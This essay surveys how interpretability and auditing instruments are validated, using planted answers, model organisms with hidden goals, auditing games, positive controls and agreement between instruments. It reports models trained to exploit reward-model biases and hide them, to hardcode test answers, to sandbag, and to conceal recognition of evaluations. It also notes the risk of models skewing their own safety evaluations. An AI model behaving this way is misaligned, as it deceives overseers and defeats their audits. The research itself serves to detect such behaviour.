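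An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model using different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, and the researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. SAEs didn't help consistently. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which included the made-up documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found.

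The result depended on which layer the NLA described. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the reason for them. The scoring involved some judgment. The researchers added a clause to an existing rubric to count evidence from a model's internals, then adjusted the rubric until Claude Opus 4.6's grades agreed with human grades on 22 reports.

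This is a more useful test than FVE because the researchers knew the right answer and reconstruction couldn't determine the winner. But it doesn't fully answer the question about privileged information. The NLA's training texts didn't include the Oxford documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had been trained on them. The verbalizer may have decoded the hidden aim from the activation, or the activation may have triggered its own knowledge of the documents. Either would help an auditor discover what the model had learned, but only the first would show that the aim was active in that response. A verbalizer copied from a version of the model that hadn't yet been trained on the documents could help distinguish between these two possibilities. The researchers report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, so the comparison should be feasible.

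## Testing instruments on systems whose contents are known

Anthropic could grade its auditing agents because it knew the model's hidden goal. Researchers can test almost any instrument this way. They put a mechanism, a fact or a goal into a network without telling whoever operates the instrument what it is. They then compare the operator's findings with what they planted, much as thermometers were calibrated against melting ice.

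One correct reading is weak evidence for an instrument because it doesn't show how often the instrument is right. Suppose a detector flags 80% of models with planted deception and 40% of clean ones, and an auditor uses it on 1,000 models, of which 50 are deceptive. It flags 40 of the deceptive models and 380 of the clean ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged models is deceptive. The auditor can estimate these rates by testing the detector on models with planted deception and on clean controls such as null networks, but has to assume that both rates hold for models in which nobody planted anything.

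### Compiled programs and specified circuits

The surest way to know which algorithm a network runs is to build the network from that algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights, partly so that researchers could calibrate interpretability tools on the resulting networks. The paper acknowledges that compiled networks are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

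*InterpBench* (2024) instead trains 86 transformers to follow known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other follows the published circuit for the indirect object task. The training method is roughly distributed alignment search in reverse. The researchers decide in advance which parts of the network should hold which variables, then adjust the weights until swapping those parts has the same effect as swapping the variables in the algorithm.

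An earlier version of the method trained only the parts that had a role in the algorithm, and it did not always produce the intended circuit. The version in *InterpBench* also trains the remaining parts, which is close to the standard Méloux and colleagues wanted explanations to meet. The paper also reports that programs that search for circuits behave similarly on these networks and on naturally trained ones, which is a good sign for this one type of instrument.

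A network can have more than one correct description, even when its builder knows what it was designed to hold. If an engineer builds a small layer to hold two numbers for the next layer to add, an instrument might report that the layer holds their sum and their difference. A tester relying on the engineer's notes would mark this wrong, although the instrument has only described the same contents using rotated axes. A planted answer shows only that one description is correct. To count a different description as an error, the tester has to show that the two conflict, for example by finding an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

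### Hidden goals and auditing games

Nobody can specify a large language model part by part, so researchers plant a behavior by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further. They call the result a model organism, a term from biology. The trainers know what they taught the model to do, but not which internal mechanism does it. They can therefore check an auditor's conclusions about the model's behavior and aims, but they can't directly check a claim about a circuit.

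In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with the model that exploits 52 supposed biases of reward models. Four teams of people who did not know what the model had learned tried to discover its objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. The planted biases are so odd that an auditor would be unlikely to guess them. One is that reward models penalize a feature of the programming language Kotlin. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for words that fine-tuning has made more or less likely, picked out "Kotlin" and "chocolate" from a model with these biases. On Spanish text, it picked out color words, which match another of the biases.

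In a game that Taylor and colleagues ran the same year, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviors, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on made-up documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which also penalized confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools,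 making ten guesses at the end of each attempt. The attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied prompts, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some models. For models planted using documents and given the weaker training against confessions, the average success rate was 46.9% with five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For models planted using conversations, it was about 34% either way. After the stronger training, these tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

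Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an audit can fail even when the instrument returns useful information. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. In another case, the SAE's features for AI governance led the agent to a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 of 16. Two tools that only prompted the model led the agent to the bias in 15 of 16.

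The success rate measures the instrument and the agent together. It also doesn't account for false alarms, since an attempt with nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as a full success. All 56 models have a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Checking what the model learned

Fine-tuning can fail to teach what the trainers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all their Llama models displayed the planted behavior more than the original model did. They also released versions based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues screened 13 of these using criteria fixed in advance (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, 2026). Only seven showed the stated behavior clearly enough to pass, so an instrument that found nothing in the other six might have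 been right.

A model can also show the planted behavior for a reason its trainers did not intend. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* while building a test for detectors of evaluation awareness. Developers usually measure such awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, but this count can be misleading. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of evaluations, while the older Opus 4.5 recognized only 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

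A detector that reads activations might catch the unspoken cases, but checking it requires knowing, prompt by prompt, whether the model had recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to provide that label:

1. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 made-up documents about a company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
2. They collected the model's responses and had another model delete any reasoning about evaluations or the symbol.
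3. They trained the model to prefer the edited responses, so that it would print the symbol without discussing the reason.

They built their detectors on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. The detectors read activations from before the symbol appeared. The score, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher reading to a random response with the symbol than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results from just before the model starts its reasoning, where the detectors generally did best.

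| Detector | Real user chats | Reasoning problems | EvalAwareBench | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten probes | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Probe from an earlier study | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Best Jacobian Lens readout | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Best activation oracle readout | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness. The Jacobian Lens translates an activation into the words it makes more likely.

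The best of the ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 over the four sets. The researchers had derived four probes from pairs of prompts that state outright whether the model is being tested, and their medians were only 0.45 to 0.56. One of these is the probe that scored 0.93 on the reasoning problems, but that score means little because every prompt in that set begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The activation oracle's median was 0.632, but the same model without its oracle training reached 0.580 when the researchers could again choose the best readout.

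These results are poor if the symbol marks what its designers intended. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a safety test of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues compared the symbol's appearances with the original model's remarks about being tested. The symbol tended to appear where the original had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), and was slightly less likely to appear where the original had remarked on the tester's intentions (−0.09). "Prints § when it recognizes an evaluation" and "prints § when it sees an exam question" both fit most of this.

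System prompts partly separate recognizing an evaluation from recognizing exam questions. The symbol's rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, and its rate on MMLU fell to 0.1% when the prompt stated that it wasn't. A model that only detected exam questions would not respond this way. But telling the model that it was in deployment left the MMLU rate at 98.3%, which Donnelly and colleagues explain by noting that a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Most likely, the model learned something about evaluation but usually recognizes only one kind. If so, a probe that correctly detected suspicion of a tester's motives would score badly here. This can't explain all the failures, because the best of the ten probes at the start of the reasoning was trained on remarks about test questions, and its median was only 0.641.

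### Positive controls

Training a model organism takes substantial resources, and a researcher can often get part of the benefit by testing an instrument on something the network is already known to contain. This serves as a positive control, a case in which the right answer is "present". If the instrument misses it, its other reports of absence are not reliable evidence.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a test of whether language models use moral concepts when they refuse a request. He found three directions in the activations that reflect moral content, then measured how much of another direction's length lay in the space they span, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A low score for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal and moral content are separate.

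The test used the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the last position before its reply, where refusal is determined. The positive controls, moral directions that had not been used to build the space, scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Random directions with the same overall pattern of variation as the activations scored above 0.557 only 5% of the time. The test therefore couldn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones, so a low score for refusal at that position would not have been evidence of absence.

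The cause was that activations at this position vary in very few ways. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th main direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a PR of 10, and if one direction has nearly all the variance, the PR is close to 1. At the decision position it was 14.7. In a space with d equal dimensions, a random direction has on average 3/d of its squared length in any given three of them, so its typical score is about √(3/14.7) = 0.45. That is as high as the moral directions scored. Over the words of the request, the PR was at least 40, which would put the typical random score at 0.27 or lower and leave a real moral direction room to stand out.

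A low PR alone doesn't rule out a position. In GPT-OSS-20B the PR was also low, but the moral directions scored 0.53, above the random threshold of 0.48, so the test could still detect them.

The same approach helped explain why an interchange intervention on Llama-3.1-8B had an erratic effect on refusal from one pair of prompts to the next. The same swaps changed the model's moral judgments consistently, so the procedure worked. The effect on refusal was erratic because the model already refused between 83% and 100% of the requests tested, which left little room for refusal to rise.

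All these examples come from one research program, and Reblitz-Richardson points out that he can list only the failures he caught. A positive control must also resemble the real target. Collins's objection to calibrating gravitational-wave detectors on a substitute signal applies here, because an instrument might detect moral content in ordinary sentences but miss a form of it that matters only when the model refuses.

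### Published circuits as an answer key for AI agents

AI agents now carry out interpretability research, choosing experiments and describing what each part of a network does. A natural way to grade them is to check whether they reproduce circuits that human researchers have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this with six published analyses. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of each circuit and asked it to work out their roles, and GPT-5 judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, as did a simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and answered in one pass.

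The published answers are themselves descriptions of internals that nobody had planted, and some look doubtful. One paper had called an attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so an agent that reported its results accurately would have lost marks. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

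The answers had also already been published. When asked about the indirect object circuit, Claude listed its attention heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognizing the task, and its answers had been imperfect, so the researchers could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. For another task, it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. The field has few well-studied circuits, which makes informed guessing easier.

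Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results with real ones to find out how much the agent relied on its experiments. Accuracy on the indirect object task barely fell until the scrambled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent needed some real data, so memory can't account for all of its accuracy. Accuracy may have held up below 70% because the agent was falling back on memory, or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

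One proposed score needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The evaluation measured that change for every pair of heads in five of the tasks and checked whether heads that an analysis had grouped together were closer to each other than to the rest. The researchers' published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored between −0.18 and −0.28, and the agent's average was near zero. The score depends on the network's behavior rather than anyone's opinion, but it covers only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still be wrong about what every group does.

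### From planted to natural mechanisms

Results on planted answers are useful to an auditor only if natural mechanisms are about as easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a strong reason for doubt. They ran 33 model organisms and the models they were made from on 10,000 random web texts, and took the average difference in activations over the first five tokens:

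δ = h_tuned − h_original

δ revealed the planted topics even though the texts were unrelated to them. For a model trained on false facts about baking, δ translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model respond to an unrelated prompt with a recipe. An agent based on GPT-5, given these results and five exchanges with the models, identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 exchanges but no access to internals did so for 39%.

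Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its error by keeping that topic active all the time. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training texts and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary texts. Mixing equal amounts of ordinary web text and planted material kept the agents from identifying more than the general topic, but it also weakened the planted beliefs in some models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An instrument that does well on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting a trace that a hidden aim that arose naturally would not leave.

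In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internals helped most with models trained on 40,000 documents about a single behavior. They helped little with models whose training was half ordinary conversation, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

More recent work confirms that the training recipe matters but doesn't agree on the best one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 small organisms with seven training techniques. They found that how easily instruments could read a planted behavior depended heavily on the technique, the behavior and the model, even after they adjusted for how strongly each organism showed the behavior. Organisms whose planted data formed part of a normal training run were often harder to read. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted objective.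 *How to train your model organism* (2026), which studied medical models, advises against mixing in chat data and recommends shifting the finished weights back towards the original model. These recommendations may not conflict, because the added data was different. Either way, an instrument's success rate on models trained with one recipe is weak evidence of how well it will work on models trained with another.

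Researchers can also test instruments on natural behavior, without planting anything. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI investigator look for surprising responses and edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. The measured effects of such edits serve as an answer key that doesn't depend on a theory of the model's internals.

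Karvonen and colleagues then asked another agent to predict, from the original conversation, which edits would change the behavior. SAEs, activation oracles and an NLA had all helped in earlier games with planted behaviors, but none improved the predictions here. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings for each tool didn't change it.

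The contrast is less clear than it looks because the tests differed in their task as well as their models. Auditing games involve finding what a model is hiding, whereas this test involved identifying which feature of a prompt caused a response, and the predictor could already read the prompt and the response. An instrument could therefore be good at revealing hidden content and still fail this test. The tools' output usually mentioned both the supposed cause and the behavior, but for edits that did change the behavior, the NLA's text explicitly linked the two only 0.6% of the time.

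Kane and colleagues tested their own method on both kinds of behavior. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while updating only a small random share of the trainable weights. They assume that a model that already has the tendency will need less training to show it. The method distinguished the seven Qwen organisms from the original model. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. An earlier search over many prompts had found this behavior, but had not found the model lashing out in anger or recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights updated, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviors stayed at zero.

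This evidence of transfer is encouraging, and it comes from a natural behavior that other researchers had already documented. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to suspect a behavior before testing for it, and a positive result doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it.

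## Agreement between instruments that fail for different reasons

Planted answers show how well an instrument works on systems that researchers have altered, but they can't confirm a description of an unaltered system. To test such a description, a researcher can apply a second instrument to the same network and see whether it supports the same description. Philosophers of science call a finding robust if several independent methods lead to it. Robustness is good evidence when the methods fail for different reasons, which is hard to arrange when researchers build them from the same data and models.

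### Microscopes and mesosomes

Ian Hacking gave the best-known version of the argument in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). An electron microscope shows small dense bodies in blood platelets, and a biologist might worry that the microscope creates them. A fluorescence microscope, which relies on light given off by a stained cell rather than on electrons passing through it, shows bodies in the same places. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated physical processes kept producing the same false pattern. He also noted that people can draw a lettered grid, shrink it until it is too small to see, and read the letters through a microscope. The grid works like a planted answer because its makers know what should appear.

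William Wimsatt warned in 1981 that robustness can be an illusion. Many mathematical models of evolution had led to the same conclusion, that selection between groups of organisms has little effect. Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak, so another model with the same assumptions would have added no evidence.

Sylvia Culp argued that methods are independent when they don't rely on the same assumptions to turn raw data into a finding. Her test case was the mesosome, a pocket-like structure that electron microscopes showed in bacteria from the 1950s onwards. Microbiologists eventually decided that their methods of preparing the cells had produced it. Nicolas Rasmussen claimed that robustness, or agreement between different techniques, had not helped them settle the question, because different techniques had supported both sides.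 Culp replied that the evidence against mesosomes came from a wider variety of techniques, while the techniques that showed them had preparation steps in common. On her account, extra micrographs of cells prepared in the same way add little evidence.

Jacob Stegenga raised two objections in 2009 to relying on robustness, the agreement of different methods. The first is that methods often disagree, as they did about whether influenza spreads mainly through the air or by contact, and robustness doesn't help researchers decide what to do then. The methods may also measure things that are hard to compare. His second objection is that nobody has a satisfactory account of independence. Almost no two methods qualify as independent if they may not share any assumptions, but almost any two do if one different assumption is enough. It is more sensible to require that they not share the assumption most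 in doubt, but researchers then have to know which one that is.

Both kinds of disagreement occur in interpretability. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, compares two ways of finding out whether that model thought about how its training would be graded. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its visible reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. A verbalizer found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. Much of this gap exists because being aware of a grader is broader than gaming it. The verbalizer's figure for exploiting the grader was about 0.5%, and Anthropic considered some of those cases benign. The remaining gap could mean that the model had thoughts it didn't write down, or that the verbalizer gave false alarms.

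In another case, an NLA's explanations revealed less than the model's visible text. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often than the NLA's explanations did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, which explains part of the shortfall. But explanations of tokens right next to the model's remark didn't mention a test either. The model's own words are about the best check available here, so the NLA probably missed something that was there.

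### What a second positive result adds

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 2,000 conversations a model represents as tests, and the true share is 10%. An instrument correctly flags 90% of the conversations that the model represents as tests and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It will flag 180 of the 200 real cases and 360 of the other 1,800 conversations. The chance that a flagged conversation is a real case is therefore 180/540, or 33%.

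The auditor then uses a second instrument with the same error rates. How much another positive result adds depends on how often the second instrument just repeats the first one's result:

| Second instrument | Real cases flagged by both | False alarms from both | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| Copies the first half the time | 171 | 216 | 44% |
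| Always copies the first | 180 | 360 | 33% |

If c is the share of cases in which it copies, a second positive multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

This is 4.5 when c is 0, about 1.6 when c is 0.5, and 1 when c is 1. Real instruments rarely copy each other, but a shared source of error has a similar effect.

Shared false alarms weaken the evidence from agreement more than shared misses do. If the two instruments always give the same false alarms but miss real cases independently, the probability that the claim is true after two positives is 162/522, or 31%. This is slightly lower than after one positive, because the second instrument misses some real cases but repeats every false alarm.

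Disagreement is informative even when the instruments share some errors. If the first instrument gives a positive and the second a negative, the chance that the claim is true falls to about 6%. This figure is the same whether the second instrument never copies the first or copies it half the time, because the two can disagree only when the second has not copied.

This partly answers Stegenga's objection about conflicting evidence, provided that someone knows the error rates. A negative result counts against a claim only if the instrument would probably have detected the thing if it were there. In Anthropic's audit of a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, NLA text mentioned known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea. The researchers had trained it on generic text, and an earlier study had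 found that auditors didn't reach the answer using SAEs trained without the made-up documents about these biases. The lack of a general SAE feature was therefore very weak evidence against the NLA, which turned out to be right.

### Where shared errors come from

Two instruments trained on the same activations can pick up the same accidental correlation in the data. If most of the positive film reviews in a sample are about comedies, a probe and an SAE may both fail to separate praise from comedy. Their agreement would then reflect the choice of reviews.

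Probes, SAEs and most steering methods also assume that a network represents things as directions. If a network stores a variable in some other way, these tools could all miss it, and five failures to find it would be little better evidence of its absence than one. An NLA may be able to read information that isn't stored linearly, which makes it a useful complement to linear tools.

Language models are another shared source of error, because researchers use them to label features, write training examples and grade results. In the NLA study, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the guesses for the warm start, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims in the explanations were true of the input, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the audits. A misreading that Claude models tend to make could enter at several of these stages. Two of the researchers checked one grader by hand on 186 explanations, and it agreed with them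 97% of the time about whether the text mentioned an evaluation. This is good evidence that the grader read the explanations correctly, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were right about the model.

Anthropic also tests whether its models favor text that they believe Claude wrote. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for that model and Opus 4.6. The LessWrong essay points out that this test varies only the label. A judge could be unaffected by the label and still overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one.

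Using different instruments doesn't correct for bias in the team that uses them. Researchers who expect a certain result are more likely to look for a bug when an instrument's output contradicts that expectation than when it matches. They also choose which cases to publish. A second team using the same instruments can correct for some of this, but its results will still be affected by the instruments' errors.

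### Models that help to evaluate themselves

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a shared source of error that earlier sciences didn't have. Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure its capabilities, and that teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

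Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it considered dangerous, coherent misaligned goals unlikely in models trained under its current practices and had found no evidence of them in this one. The lack of evidence is weaker support to the extent that the search relied on code or analysis from the same model. The argument about training practices doesn't have this problem, but it is only as good as the assessments of earlier models. Even a well-meaning model may write a faulty grader and then approve the results if it misunderstands how a test should work.

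The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists public evidence that includes METR's own measurements and outside research, but also Anthropic's report and system card. METR's conclusions are therefore more independent on some points than on others.

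Later documents show that the practice continued in other forms. In its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted altering the results of AI safety research as a way for a model to cause harm, but didn't believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. For the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026, the previous model, Opus 4.7, summarized training transcripts and scored how well its successor followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. A version of Opus 4.7 was also one of two models that ran the automated audits. According to the LessWrong essay, the card acknowledges that these scores may inherit the judge's biases. Mythos Preview read a near-final draft of the card and found it mostly accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

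An earlier Claude model is a somewhat better judge than the model under test because it has no obvious stake in the result, but it still comes from the same family and a similar training process. Outside testers provide a more independent check. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs both tested Opus 4.8, although they partly used Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic first released, to run evaluations similar to the company's own. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that external testing was consistent with the company's conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. Such agreement is most convincing when the testers wrote their own tests and graders.

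Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argued that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommended checking AI graders against human experts. Human experts also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones as Claude.

### The cached answer

One case from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how hard it can be to judge whether two instruments are independent. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

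NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later drew on this cached answer. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which uses gradients (how fast an output changes as something inside the network changes slightly) to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a result. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question. A feature for the tool's answer, which ended in 92, was also present, but the earlier answer had more influence.

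The model's behavior alone had already ruled out copying from the tool, since a copied answer would have been 492. The instruments added evidence about when the model calculated 491. It might have done so while reading the question or only after seeing the tool's reply, and both instruments supported the earlier time.

The two instruments seem fairly independent on this point. The NLA's main weakness is that its verbalizer, a copy of Opus 4.6, can do arithmetic and write a plausible story about a remembered answer. An SAE feature can't produce such a story. Its label can be wrong, but it would be quite a coincidence for a mislabeled feature to match the last two digits of the right answer. However, the same company built both instruments and trained them to reconstruct the same network's activations. The researchers also had an idea of what to look for from the NLA's output before they made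 the graph, so they may have paid less attention to other explanations.

The two accounts also differed slightly. The NLA text suggested that the model used its cached answer instead of the tool's result, while the graph showed that it attended to both and gave more weight to the cached answer. Ignoring a tool's result is a different problem from considering it and rejecting it.

An auditor would mainly want to know whether the model meant to deceive the user. NLA explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. The graph doesn't test this interpretation because it traces where the number came from, so the most important claim in the case rests on the NLA explanations alone.

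NLA explanations also generally agree well with SAE features, but mostly on broad themes. The researchers found that many specific claims in the explanations were false even though SAE features supported the explanations overall, so this agreement does not confirm each individual claim.

### Separating the property from the method

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether measurements agree because of what they measure or how they measure it. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix requires at least two traits and at least two methods, with every method measuring every trait. Suppose that a probe and a verbalizer each score the same passages for deception and for fiction, with these made-up results:

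| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deception by probe and deception by verbalizer | 0.5 |
| Deception by probe and fiction by verbalizer | 0.4 |
| Deception by probe and fiction by probe | 0.7 |

The correlation of 0.5 between the probe's and the verbalizer's deception scores is not enough to show that both instruments detect deception. The probe's deception scores correlate more strongly with its own fiction scores, and almost as strongly with the verbalizer's fiction scores. The instruments may be responding to something that deception and fiction have in common. Campbell and Fiske wanted scores for the same trait to agree across methods, and to agree more closely than scores for different traits, even when those come from the same method.

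Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied the matrix to scores for 100 single neurons and 100 SAE features from the small language model Pythia-70M. "Faithfulness" scores measured how much the model's output changed when they altered a feature. "Readability" scores measured how similar in meaning the words associated with the feature were.

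They first dropped four scores as unreliable, including one that used GPT-4 to write and test a label for each feature and gave different results when repeated. Most of the other scores were fixed calculations, which pass a repeatability test automatically. For the words that activate a feature, the GPT-4 score matched people's ratings of readability about as well as the best automatic score did, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.56. For the words that a feature makes more likely, its correlation was 0.09, while the best automatic scores reached more than 0.6. So an unreliable score can be about as valid as a repeatable one for some purposes and much worse for others.

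Among the remaining scores, different measures of faithfulness had an average correlation of about 0.5, while their correlations with readability were between 0.0 and 0.3. This looks like the pattern that Campbell and Fiske wanted, but no single method measured both faithfulness and readability, so the low correlations could be due to the difference in methods. Readability allows a fairer test, because the same methods measured it for the words that activate a feature and for the words that the feature makes more likely. The correlations between these two kinds of readability were below 0.15, so using the same method produced little agreement by itself. Method did have some effect on the faithfulness scores, which agreed more when their methods altered features in the same way or measured the change in output in the same way.

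A much larger study suggests such effects are common in AI testing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Some benchmarks with similar designs, such as a shared scoring format, agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. One accuracy score meant to measure social bias produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. These benchmarks measure behavior, but there is no reason to think tests of internals avoid this problem.

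### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The two-instrument example assumed known error rates. In 1980 the statisticians S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed how to estimate them when nobody knows which cases are real, a common problem with medical tests. Their method applies two tests to two groups with different rates of the disease.

The calculation is easiest when both tests have the same detection rate s and false-alarm rate f. If a share π of a group has the disease, the share p₁ that one test flags and the share p₂ that both flag are

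p₁ = πs + (1 − π)f

p₂ = πs² + (1 − π)f²

Combining these removes the unknown π:

p₂ = (s + f)p₁ − sf

Each group gives one point on this line. With the earlier error rates, a group in which 10% of cases are real gives p₁ = 0.27 and p₂ = 0.117, and a group in which 50% are real gives 0.55 and 0.425. The slope is (0.425 − 0.117)/(0.55 − 0.27) = 1.1, so s + f = 1.1, which gives sf = 0.18. The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.9 and 0.2. If the tests do better than chance, 0.9 must be the detection rate.

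In general, the two tests can have different error rates. The six unknowns are then the two detection rates, the two false-alarm rates and the share of real cases in each group. Each group has four possible combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 1, so it gives three independent numbers. Two groups give six, which is just enough. One group would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

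The method makes three assumptions:

- The groups contain different shares of real cases.
- Each test has the same error rates in both groups.
- Among real cases, and separately among the others, one test's errors are independent of the other's.

The assumption of independent errors is the one most likely to fail for instruments built from the same model. If the second instrument copies the first instrument's result half the time, p₂ rises to 0.1935 in one group and 0.4875 in the other. The method then gives a detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, when the true figures are 90% and 20%. If the second instrument always copies, the two never disagree, and the method gives both a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. With only two instruments and two groups, the method uses all the data to make its estimates, so none is left to reveal the mistake.

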